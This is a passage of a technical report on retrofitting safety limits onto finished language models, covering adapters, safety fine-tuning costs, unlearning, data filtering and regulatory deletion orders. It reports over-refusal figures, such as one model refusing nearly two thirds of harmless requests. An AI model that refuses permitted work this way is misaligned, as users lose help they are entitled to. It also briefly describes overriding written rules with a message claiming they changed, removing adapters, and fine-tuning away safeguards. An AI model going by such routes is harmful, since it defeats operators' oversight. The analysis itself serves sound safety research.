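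*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) puts written safety rules in the model's standing instructions and trains the model on examples in which the right answer to a request depends on those rules. The researchers gave each answer a combined score for helpfulness and safety under the current rules. The trained model scored higher than models that received the rules and a few examples without this training. The method resembles using a separate guard model that reads the rules, except that the main model applies them itself. Operators can redefine harm by editing the rules, but they can't use them to ask for half as many violations.

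Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, provide an actual dial. The researchers, who work at Apple, attach a small network called an adapter to a finished model. The adapter uses the model's internal calculations but leaves its weights unchanged. Before a language model produces each token, it gives every possible token a score. The system combines the two sets of scores:

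combined score = w × model's score + (1 − w) × adapter's score

The adapter has no effect at w = 1, and its scores alone determine the output at w = 0. Suppose the model scores "Sure" at 4 and "Sorry" at 1, while the adapter scores them at 0 and 5. At w = 0.75, the combined scores are 3 for "Sure" and 2 for "Sorry", so "Sure" wins. Lowering w to 0.5 changes them to 2 and 3, so "Sorry" wins.

In the targeted version, a classifier checks each request, and the adapter takes effect only if the classifier flags it. Krishna and colleagues tested this version on Zephyr-7B, a model with no explicit safety training. They tried two adapters, a small separate network and a retrained copy of the model's last two layers.

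| System | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harmful help (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | Safety (JailbreakBench, higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr without safety training | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Small adapter, full strength | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Copied layers, full strength | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |

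The small adapter was at least as safe as ordinary safety training and kept about 98% of the conversation score, compared with 90% for ordinary training. It added less than 2% to the computation. The conversation score stayed high because the classifier leaves harmless requests to the original model. When the researchers applied the small adapter to every request, its best setting was w = 0.4, which cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45%. Higher settings quickly made the conversation worse, so part of the dial's range was unusable.

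A given setting, such as w = 0.4, also doesn't guarantee that the model will meet a stated limit, such as answering fewer than 1 in 200 restricted queries. A developer would have to test different settings until one met the limit, and if the model still failed at w = 0, there would be no stricter setting to try. But a developer with access to the weights can add an adapter to a model that wasn't designed to be adjustable, so the method is a true retrofit.

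### Turning the dial the other way

An operator who can tighten a limit by changing a number can loosen it just as easily. At w = 1, Krishna and colleagues' system is Zephyr without safety training, which scored 15 on JailbreakBench. Setting w back to 1 takes no training data or computing power.

One reply is to restrict who can change the setting. Zhang and colleagues intend only authorised users to edit the safety rules. A company that hosts its own model can keep an adapter's setting on its servers, where users cannot change it. Written rules are harder to protect because the model receives them as text, like the user's messages. An attacker can try to override them by writing a message that claims the rules have changed.

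Access controls don't restrain the operator, who may have the strongest reason to loosen the limit. In the delivery example, each extra unit of cost between 4 and 20 adds 2.5 units of reward. Ordinary software could reject any limit above the legal maximum and record every change, but this only helps if the operator can't replace that software.

A safer design is to make even the loosest setting acceptable. Krishna and colleagues chose a model without safety training to measure the adapter's effect clearly. A developer could instead start with a model that already meets the current requirement and train the adapter to make it stricter. The loosest setting would then restore the current safeguards, although the model would still have any loss of ability caused by its original safety training.

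The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because a little fine-tuning can undo ordinary safety training anyway. But fine-tuning requires collecting harmful examples and running the training, whereas anyone who downloads a model with a separate adapter can just leave the adapter out.

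## How much ability does further safety training cost?

Further training makes a model's behaviour stricter by changing the model's own weights, which a removable adapter leaves unchanged. The model's other abilities also depend on those weights, so the training can weaken them. In published results, scores on reasoning tests fell by anywhere from about 1 to almost 40 percentage points, and much of that range seems to come from how researchers ran the training.

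### How the training works

Suppose a new rule forbids help with a type of fraud that a model used to assist. The developer collects perhaps 1,000 requests for such help and pairs each with the response the rule now requires, written by people or another model. Software compares the model's prediction for each token of the response with the token in the example, and calculates how to change each weight to make the correct token more likely. It changes the weights slightly, by an amount the learning rate sets, then moves on to the next examples. It usually goes through the whole set several times.

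This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it minimises

loss = −(average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole example response. Raising p from 10% to 90% lowers the loss for that example from 2.3 to 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to mathematics or programming, so a change that makes refusals more likely and algebra worse still lowers the loss.

The examples used in safety training can also teach unwanted habits. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some safety datasets pair every harmful request with the same few words of reasoning and a refusal. A model trained on these examples may also start to reason more briefly about unrelated questions, such as physics problems.

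### The first measurements

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three 32-billion-weight reasoning models on two kinds of data, using 1,000 examples and five passes. DirectRefusal contains short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning written by another model. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

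| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO 32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer, but GPQA accuracy fell by about 15 points in two of them and 23 in the other. All three came from the same ordinary model, which scored 40.4% before reasoning training. The safety training therefore erased the entire gain from reasoning training on this test, and in two cases slightly more. SafeChain did less damage to ability but also removed less harm. One of the models, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

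Training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so the computing bill was small. Nearly all of the downside was the model's loss of ability, which a developer who looked only at that bill would miss.

### Rephrasing the examples first

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the loss of ability came from training a model to imitate text unlike its own. They have the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then train it on the result. If the model writes more than 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they keep the original example.

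The experiments mainly used s1.1-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to an average of 38.3% of harmful requests across three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, plain training | Reasoning, rephrased data | Safety, plain training | Safety, rephrased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
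| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rephrasing preserved a great deal of ability with two of the datasets, though the model still lost 9 to 15 points. It also made the DirectRefusal model easier to trick. The share of 250 jailbreak prompts that produced unsafe answers rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. A developer with a strict limit on jailbreaks might have to skip rephrasing and accept the greater loss of ability, or add a filter.

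The safety averages also exclude a fourth test. On that test, the model trained with R1-ACT still gave harmful answers to 40% of requests, whether or not the requests were rephrased. So a model can score 98% on one set of harmful questions and do badly on another.

Xie and colleagues did most of their work on this small model. They also tested a version with 32 billion weights, where plain training on DirectRefusal cut the average reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%. With rephrasing, the score was 60.1%. The loss is therefore not limited to the smallest models, but both models belong to the same family.

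The 5,000-token limit on answers during testing is another problem. Before further safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, which is half the score of an ordinary model of the same size. That is odd for a model trained to reason, and the most likely explanation is that it often reached the limit before finishing its answer. If so, the scores partly measure whether a model finishes within the limit, and the true loss of ability could be larger or smaller than reported.

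The training settings may matter even more. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) introduced the dataset of that name and trained five other models on the same 1,000 examples, also for five passes. Reasoning scores fell by only 1.1 points on average, and by 3.0 for the model with 7 billion weights. Xie and colleagues saw a drop of 17 points with the same dataset, at a learning rate five times as high.

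Besides the learning rate, the source of the training examples may help explain why the results differ. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote the STAR-1 examples, and the five models in the original study had all learned to reason from its output, so the examples were probably already close to their own style. This fits the idea behind rephrasing. Similarity in style would also explain why training on SafeChain, which came from a relative of DeepSeek-R1, lowered DeepSeek 32B's GPQA score by only one point. Nobody has separated the two explanations by training the same model at both learning rates.

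### Staying close to the original model

If unfamiliar text does the damage, a developer should look for the smallest change in behaviour that meets the new requirement. The usual measure of that change is the KL divergence:

KL = sum over responses y of p₀(y) × log(p₀(y) ÷ p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, and p(y) is the probability after training. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 10% of the time. Training it to refuse 90% of the time requires a divergence of at least 1.8, and 99% requires at least 3.8. A stricter limit therefore forces the model further from the original, even if the wording of its refusals doesn't change. Training the model to copy someone else's wording moves it further than the requirement makes necessary.

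*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the further a model's outputs on the new task diverge from the original model's, the more it forgets. It also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, so it tends to settle on a solution near the original behaviour.

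The measure's reliability is unclear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for the result, meaning that divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and datasets, which means divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation. Divergence is a useful warning sign, but a developer would still have to test the abilities that matter.

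Another way to limit the change is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a table of weights W becomes

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, r is their width and α sets the strength of the addition. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16 million numbers independently. With r = 1, LoRA trains only 8,000.

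Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, applied LoRA to three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, using DirectRefusal, the dataset that had done so much damage in the earlier experiments. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original. A LoRA width of 1 was enough. The researchers suggest that refusing is a simple behaviour that a narrow change can produce, while full fine-tuning also disturbs many unrelated weights.

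They did not test jailbreaks, however, and LoRA no longer helped on a model without reasoning training. Xie and colleagues combined a version of LoRA with rephrased data and report 98.7% safety with no loss of reasoning. Their comparison run without rephrasing scored exactly the same as the untouched model on all three safety tests, so the training in that run apparently had almost no effect. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the success came from the rephrasing.

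A developer can also combine the weights of the original and retrained models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked best among several early remedies, but that a slight loss of ability remained.

### Old data and checked rewards

Mixing ordinary problems into the safety data also trains a model to keep its other abilities. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom retrained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and six smaller models derived from it. They used about 50,000 examples of safe responses and worked reasoning. The largest falls were 3.1 points in mathematics, 1.8 in science and 4.1 in coding, and one model gained 5 points in science. The safety gain was also modest.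 On average, the models' refusal rate for risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, and harmful answers fell from 2.8% to 1.3%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combine mixed data with reinforcement learning. Another language model scores each response to a harmful request on four points:

- whether the reasoning recognises the danger
- whether the whole response is free of harmful content
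- whether the answer agrees with the reasoning
- whether it offers the user something useful

For the ordinary problems, software checks the mathematical answer or runs the program the model wrote.

At each step, the method calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

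s′ = s − (min(0, s · r) ÷ |r|²) × r

Let s be the safety change to a model's weights and r the reasoning change. When the two conflict, s · r is negative. For example, in a hypothetical model with two weights, let s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2). Then s · r = −2, and removing the part of s that opposes r gives a corrected change of (3, 0). The first weight, which affects only safety, still changes by 3, but the second no longer moves against reasoning.

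This protects reasoning only to a first approximation. Large training steps can still do harm, and so can conflicts with abilities that the ordinary problems don't use.

On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, SAVeR² raised average safety from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. That is a far smaller loss than Xie and colleagues reported, but most of the difference can't be due to the method, because plain training on STAR-1 lowered this same model's ability by only 4.0 points. Compared with plain STAR-1 training, SAVeR² scored 3.4 points higher on ability and 10 points higher on safety, which is a useful but much less dramatic improvement.

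The average also hides a drop in the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 39.8% to 33.7%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. For the model with 671 billion weights, the main results include only one test of ability, the exam-style MMLU, where the score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to preserve ability. With two standard versions that rewarded only safety, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.4 and 3.8 points, about as much as with plain training on STAR-1. Removing the ordinary problems from the full method lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 33.7% to 30.1%, while removing the correction for conflicts lowered it to 32.5%. This suggests that the ordinary problems did more to protect coding ability than the correction did.

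### Keeping earlier safety through later updates

Training for ability can likewise damage safety. When researchers trained an ordinary model to reason, producing s1.1-32B, its rate of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. A model that meets a stricter safety limit could therefore fail to meet it after the next update.

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a way to guarantee that small systems still choose safe actions after further training. Engineers list every situation in which some action is unsafe. Software then calculates a range for each of the policy's weights. As long as every weight is within its range, the policy chooses a safe action in every listed situation. During later training, the software moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge of that range.

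To certify the ranges, the software checks how much probability the policy gives to safe actions. Suppose a robot has four possible actions, three of them safe. If the safe actions together get more than 75% of the probability, at least one of them must get more than 25%, and the unsafe action must get less than 25%. A robot that always takes its most probable action will then choose a safe one.

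The researchers trained a policy to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained it on a lake with holes in different places. All the retrained policies mastered the new lake, and the table shows how they then did on the old one. The middle row is for a common method that penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them.

| Retraining method | Dangerous situations handled safely | Runs on the old lake with no unsafe step | Runs on the old lake that reached the goal |
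|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% |

SafeAdapt guarantees safety but not success, so a policy can avoid every hole on the old lake and still fail to reach the goal. The method needs a complete list of dangerous situations, which nobody could write for a chatbot, and a starting policy that already meets the safety requirement. If a regulator tightens the limit and the current policy fails it, there is no safe region to certify, so the developer must first use another method to make the policy comply.

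### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become less useful by refusing too many requests, even if its mathematics scores don't drop. Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Sun and colleagues compared several versions of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three tests of this kind.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
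|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| R1-ACT | 49% | 79% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |

*RealSafe-R1* describes training a model on 15,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, and claims in its title to add safety "without compromising reasoning capability". The model nevertheless refused almost two thirds of a set of harmless requests. These requests were designed to be confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, though a pharmacist or a crime novelist might see many.

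SAVeR² refused 48% of harmless requests when trained without harmless examples. Adding such examples more than halved this over-refusal, but raised the share of harmful requests handled unsafely from about 1% to 4%. The main safety results for this model match the version without the harmless examples. Comparisons between methods need safety, ability and refusal figures that all describe the same version.

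The mix of harmful and harmless requests in the training examples matters more than the number of examples. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples from STAR-1 made s1.1-7B about as safe as 1,000 did, but the model then answered only 30% of harmless requests on one test, compared with 49% after the full set. It answered 81% after training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests and teaches the model to judge each request, but only 44% after training on ten R1-ACT examples that all contained harmful requests.

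### Do large developers' models lose as much?

The companies that have retrained DeepSeek-R1 report that it lost little ability. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's version produced less than half as much harmful content on a test of 320 requests and kept all of its reasoning ability. It now declines to print the lyrics of "Piano Man" or explain how to steal a car. But only 110,000 of its roughly 460,000 training examples concerned safety. The rest taught it to answer questions on topics that DeepSeek had blocked, so Microsoft loosened one requirement while tightening another.

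Huawei helped develop a version of DeepSeek that blocks harmful and politically sensitive content. According to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, the company said the changes reduced performance by less than 1%. The model blocked nearly 100% of plain harmful requests but only 40% of those disguised with role-play or coded text. A small loss of ability is less impressive if the training provides so little protection against jailbreaks.

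These results suggest that a loss of 15 or 20 points is avoidable in a large model. They don't show that size is the reason, because the companies also used different data, and far more of it, than the academic experiments did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such trade-offs, advises against assuming that some loss is unavoidable and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. The company reports cover over-refusal in much less detail. Microsoft measured responses on the topics it had unblocked, and China Unicom's study did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

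Microsoft tried to avoid the problem by training its MAI Thinking 1 model for safety and ability together from the start. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says the training counts both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals as defects, weighted by the severity of the possible harm. A developer can do this when building a new model, but someone retrofitting a finished one has to balance safety and ability afterwards.

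Developers can also use filters for part of the protection, so that less of it has to come from training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's own safety as moderate and reports that a separate risk control system raises it to a superior standard. People who download the weights and run the model without that system get only the moderate protection.

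## Can a dangerous ability be removed without training a new model?

A model trained to refuse a request usually retains the ability to answer it. Safety fine-tuning changes how the model uses its knowledge of viruses, for example, but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. Researchers have tried to remove such knowledge from finished models, but it tends to return after a little further training. The most durable methods involve building a new model or rebuilding much of the old one.

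### Which requirements need the ability to be gone?

Most limits on a hosted model apply to its answers. xAI's old threshold, for example, required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A developer can meet such a limit with refusals and filters, without removing the underlying knowledge from the model.

An open-weight model's underlying abilities matter more than its refusals, because anyone who downloads it can run it without filters and train the refusals away. A developer that fears someone will steal its weights has the same problem. A rule could also limit the ability itself and require testers to measure it with the safeguards switched off. A regulator may order a company to delete everything it built from unlawfully collected data, even if the resulting model behaves well.

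The kind of harm matters too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that keeping information out of a model works for precise knowledge, such as laboratory techniques, which a model learns from a small part of its training data. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) They doubt that it works for tendencies that take no special knowledge, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on all the data. A stricter limit on abusive language would therefore still need behavioural training or a filter.

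### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, a typical unlearning method. It works on the model's activations, the same internal numbers that Anthropic's probe reads.

The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model. They give it one prompt describing it as a novice in a hazardous subject and another describing it as an expert, then subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. The result, h, is roughly the direction from knowing the subject to not knowing it. Further training then minimises

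loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of |M(x) − (M₀(x) + c × h)|² over hazardous texts x

retain loss = average of |M(x) − M₀(x)|² over harmless texts x

M(x) denotes the activations of the model in training and M₀(x) those of the frozen copy. The constant c sets how far to push the model towards ignorance, and α sets how heavily training penalizes damage to other knowledge.

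Suppose a model has only two activations. On a hazardous text, the original model's activations are (4, 1). Adding c × h, which is (−3, 2), gives a target of (1, 3). Before any training, the forget loss is 3² + 2² = 13. Suppose training reaches the target but also moves the activations on a harmless text from (2, 2) to (2, 3). The forget loss is then 0 and the retain loss is 1. With α = 5, the total loss falls from 13 to 0 + 5 × 1 = 5, so the change is an improvement despite its side effect. With α = 20, the total would rise to 20, so training would produce less forgetting.

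The hazardous texts for biology were research papers, and the harmless ones came from Wikipedia. The researchers did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Other methods change the model's outputs directly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested two of these in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. GradDiff makes the model's predictions worse on hazardous text and better on harmless text. MaxEnt trains the model to treat every possible next token as equally likely when the text is hazardous. They also tested RMU, which is closely related to Contrastive Unlearn Tuning and pushes the activations in a random direction.

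All of these methods need examples of what to forget, and nobody can list every way of asking about a subject. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead proposes specifying what the model should keep and making it forget everything else. That might suit a bot that only answers questions about train tickets, but it would be a drastic way to remove a dangerous ability from a general assistant.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

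The WMDP benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to write. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote them asked about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A successful unlearning method should lower a model's score towards 25% without changing its scores on general tests.

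However, a model can score well above 25% without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also tested models without showing them the options together, by checking which answer each model assigned the highest probability.

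Even a score of 25% only describes how the model behaves now. A more demanding test is to retrain the model on the removed subject and see how quickly it recovers. If the knowledge is gone, the model should learn about as slowly as one that never had it.

### How much of the ability survives?

Lee and colleagues tested whether an ability can survive unlearning that looks complete from a model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its Korean had survived in the weights, even though its outputs showed almost no trace of it.

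The three standard unlearning methods each suppressed the unwanted skill at first, but it returned quickly with further training. Studies of larger models have found the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues write that further training can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps, and often fewer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that studies still find these techniques fragile. The term "machine unlearning" has also become contentious, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse it when they write about language models.

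The damage to other abilities varies a lot by method. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

| Method | Accuracy on addition and subtraction | Accuracy on multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 80% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

RMU did worse on both counts here. But O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal calculations on hazardous text, had only minor effects on general ability. Loss of general ability is therefore not the main objection to unlearning. Unlearning may be a useful extra layer behind the filters for a hosted model whose users can't access the weights, but it can't support a claim that the dangerous ability is gone.

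### Copying the model without the ability

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a teacher, then distilled it into a student that started from random weights. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, so it didn't inherit abilities that the teacher had merely suppressed. It relearned the removed skill far more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

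Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training any new model, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

At m = 0 nothing changes, and at m = 1 with b = 1 the student starts from scratch. The damaged student then learns to copy the undamaged teacher, usually until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills. A larger m makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% as much computing power. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

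Those figures come from very small models and artificial tasks. In a more realistic test, on Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, the method made the hazardous knowledge slower to return but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the small amount of text they used for the repair, 0.015% of the size of the original training data. That may be right, but confirming it would require a test with more text.

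The Frontier Model Forum also describes using distillation to make specialised models. One might, for example, be able to diagnose illnesses but lack the knowledge needed to develop weapons. A company would then have to build and maintain several models instead of one.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of retraining on filtered data. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

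Their filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. More than 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it labels hazardous. In a test that included ordinary web text, the word list alone caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The classifier keeps some of the wrongly flagged documents in the training data.

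The table compares a model trained on unfiltered data with three trained on filtered data. The strict filter removes every document the word list flags, without using the classifier. The mixed version uses the strict filter for most of training and adds the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
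|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Mixed | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they could still exploit clues in the options. The higher general scores of the last two models aren't a reason to filter, since most of the mixed version's gain came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage. The strict filter caused a small loss, lowering the MMLU score by 1.7 points, so "no loss" is slightly too generous.

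In these tests circuit breaking did about as well as filtering and required no retraining, but it was less durable when the models were trained further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on text about the removed subject, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Circuit breaking is therefore a poor way to meet a permanent requirement, because an honest customer could undo it by adapting the model.

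O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the bigger obstacle to be finding good data on a truly dangerous subject. Their models were also much weaker than current ones and had not been trained as chatbots.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information it is given. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when the researchers attached a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking interfered with this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every attack. The developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by connecting a database of sensitive biology only for vetted scientists.

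Newer work suggests that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This keeps the useful parts of a page that mentions medicine only once. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

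In Rathi and Radford's tests, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, although some researchers had worried that a model must know about a danger to recognise and refuse requests about it. No one knows whether this result holds for models hundreds of times larger, or what would happen if developers removed a subject such as virology from a model that biologists use every day.

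### What retraining costs

Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 3.14 × 10²² calculations to train. Building and running the full filter added 0.83% to that. Dollar figures for retraining a leading model are hard to find, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that a modern AI chip sustains 400 trillion calculations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, and that a leading model needs 10,000 times as much computation as these small ones.

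| | *Deep Ignorance* model | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 22,000 | 220 million |
| Rental cost | $55,000 | $545 million |
| Time | 11 days on 80 chips | 3 months on 100,000 chips |
| Extra cost of filtering | $450 | $4.5 million |

The cost estimate for a leading model is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars", but it covers only one successful pretraining run. The developer then has to repeat the later training and the safety tests, so the whole process would probably take closer to half a year. Customers also have to check that their products work with the new model. If Lee and colleagues' saving held at this scale, which nobody has shown, damaging and repairing the old model would cost roughly $330 million to $440 million.

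Almost all of this expense is the training run, and developers of leading models start new runs anyway. A developer that adds the filter to a run it has already planned pays only the extra 1% or so, plus the staff time to decide what to remove. Similarly, a company that is about to distill a model into a smaller version can apply unlearning first at little additional cost.

Waiting for the next model makes sense if the developer controls the current one and can limit the risk with filters and account checks in the meantime. If those safeguards are already failing badly, or a legal deadline falls before the next model will be ready, the developer shouldn't wait, and withdrawing the current model is quicker than retraining it. A developer that does wait also has to retire the old model when the new one arrives, or the dangerous ability will remain available.

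### When a regulator orders deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models several times, usually because of how they had obtained the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz, the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data on Facebook users. The order covered any algorithm that came even partly from that data. In 2021 the FTC imposed similar terms on the photo app company Everalbum, which had to delete facial recognition technology that it had improved with its users' photos. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that one commissioner welcomed this as a "course correction", because earlier settlements had let companies keep what they had built from improperly obtained data.

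The remedy then spread to cases where the model was not the main problem. The 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data, required the deletion of any models derived from that data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had alleged Kurbo trained any such models. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes other enforcers and litigants around the world taking up the idea.

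The case closest to a safety requirement involves Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. The FTC objected to how it had used facial recognition on customers, and Mintz (2024) presents the case as part of a campaign against discriminatory AI. The proposed settlement required Rite Aid to delete the customers' photos and videos and any models derived from them.

These orders avoid the problem of unlearning because the company deletes the whole model. That is tolerable for a facial recognition system that a firm can replace or do without. Deleting a general language model would destroy hundreds of millions of dollars of work and every harmless ability along with the unlawful part. Distillation might not help, because a student model that copies a model built on unlawful data is arguably still derived from that data, even if it has lost the dangerous ability.

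The FTC can order deletion under its power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. A company facing deletion over one dangerous ability would presumably argue that a filter is better tailored. The current commission may be sympathetic. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that the FTC's 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group did not require deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said all options remained open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

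### Copies the developer cannot reach

Neither a deletion order nor a retrained model changes the copies that other people already have. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than one billion times, and people have built more than 200,000 modified models from them, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Nobody has a list of where these copies run. People can run open models on any adequate computer, so researchers have to rely on indicators such as download counts, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

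A model installed on a customer's own servers is a little easier to deal with, because the developer knows who the customer is and can require updates in the contract. The customer still has to carry out the update, and if a machine has no internet connection, someone may have to visit to install it.

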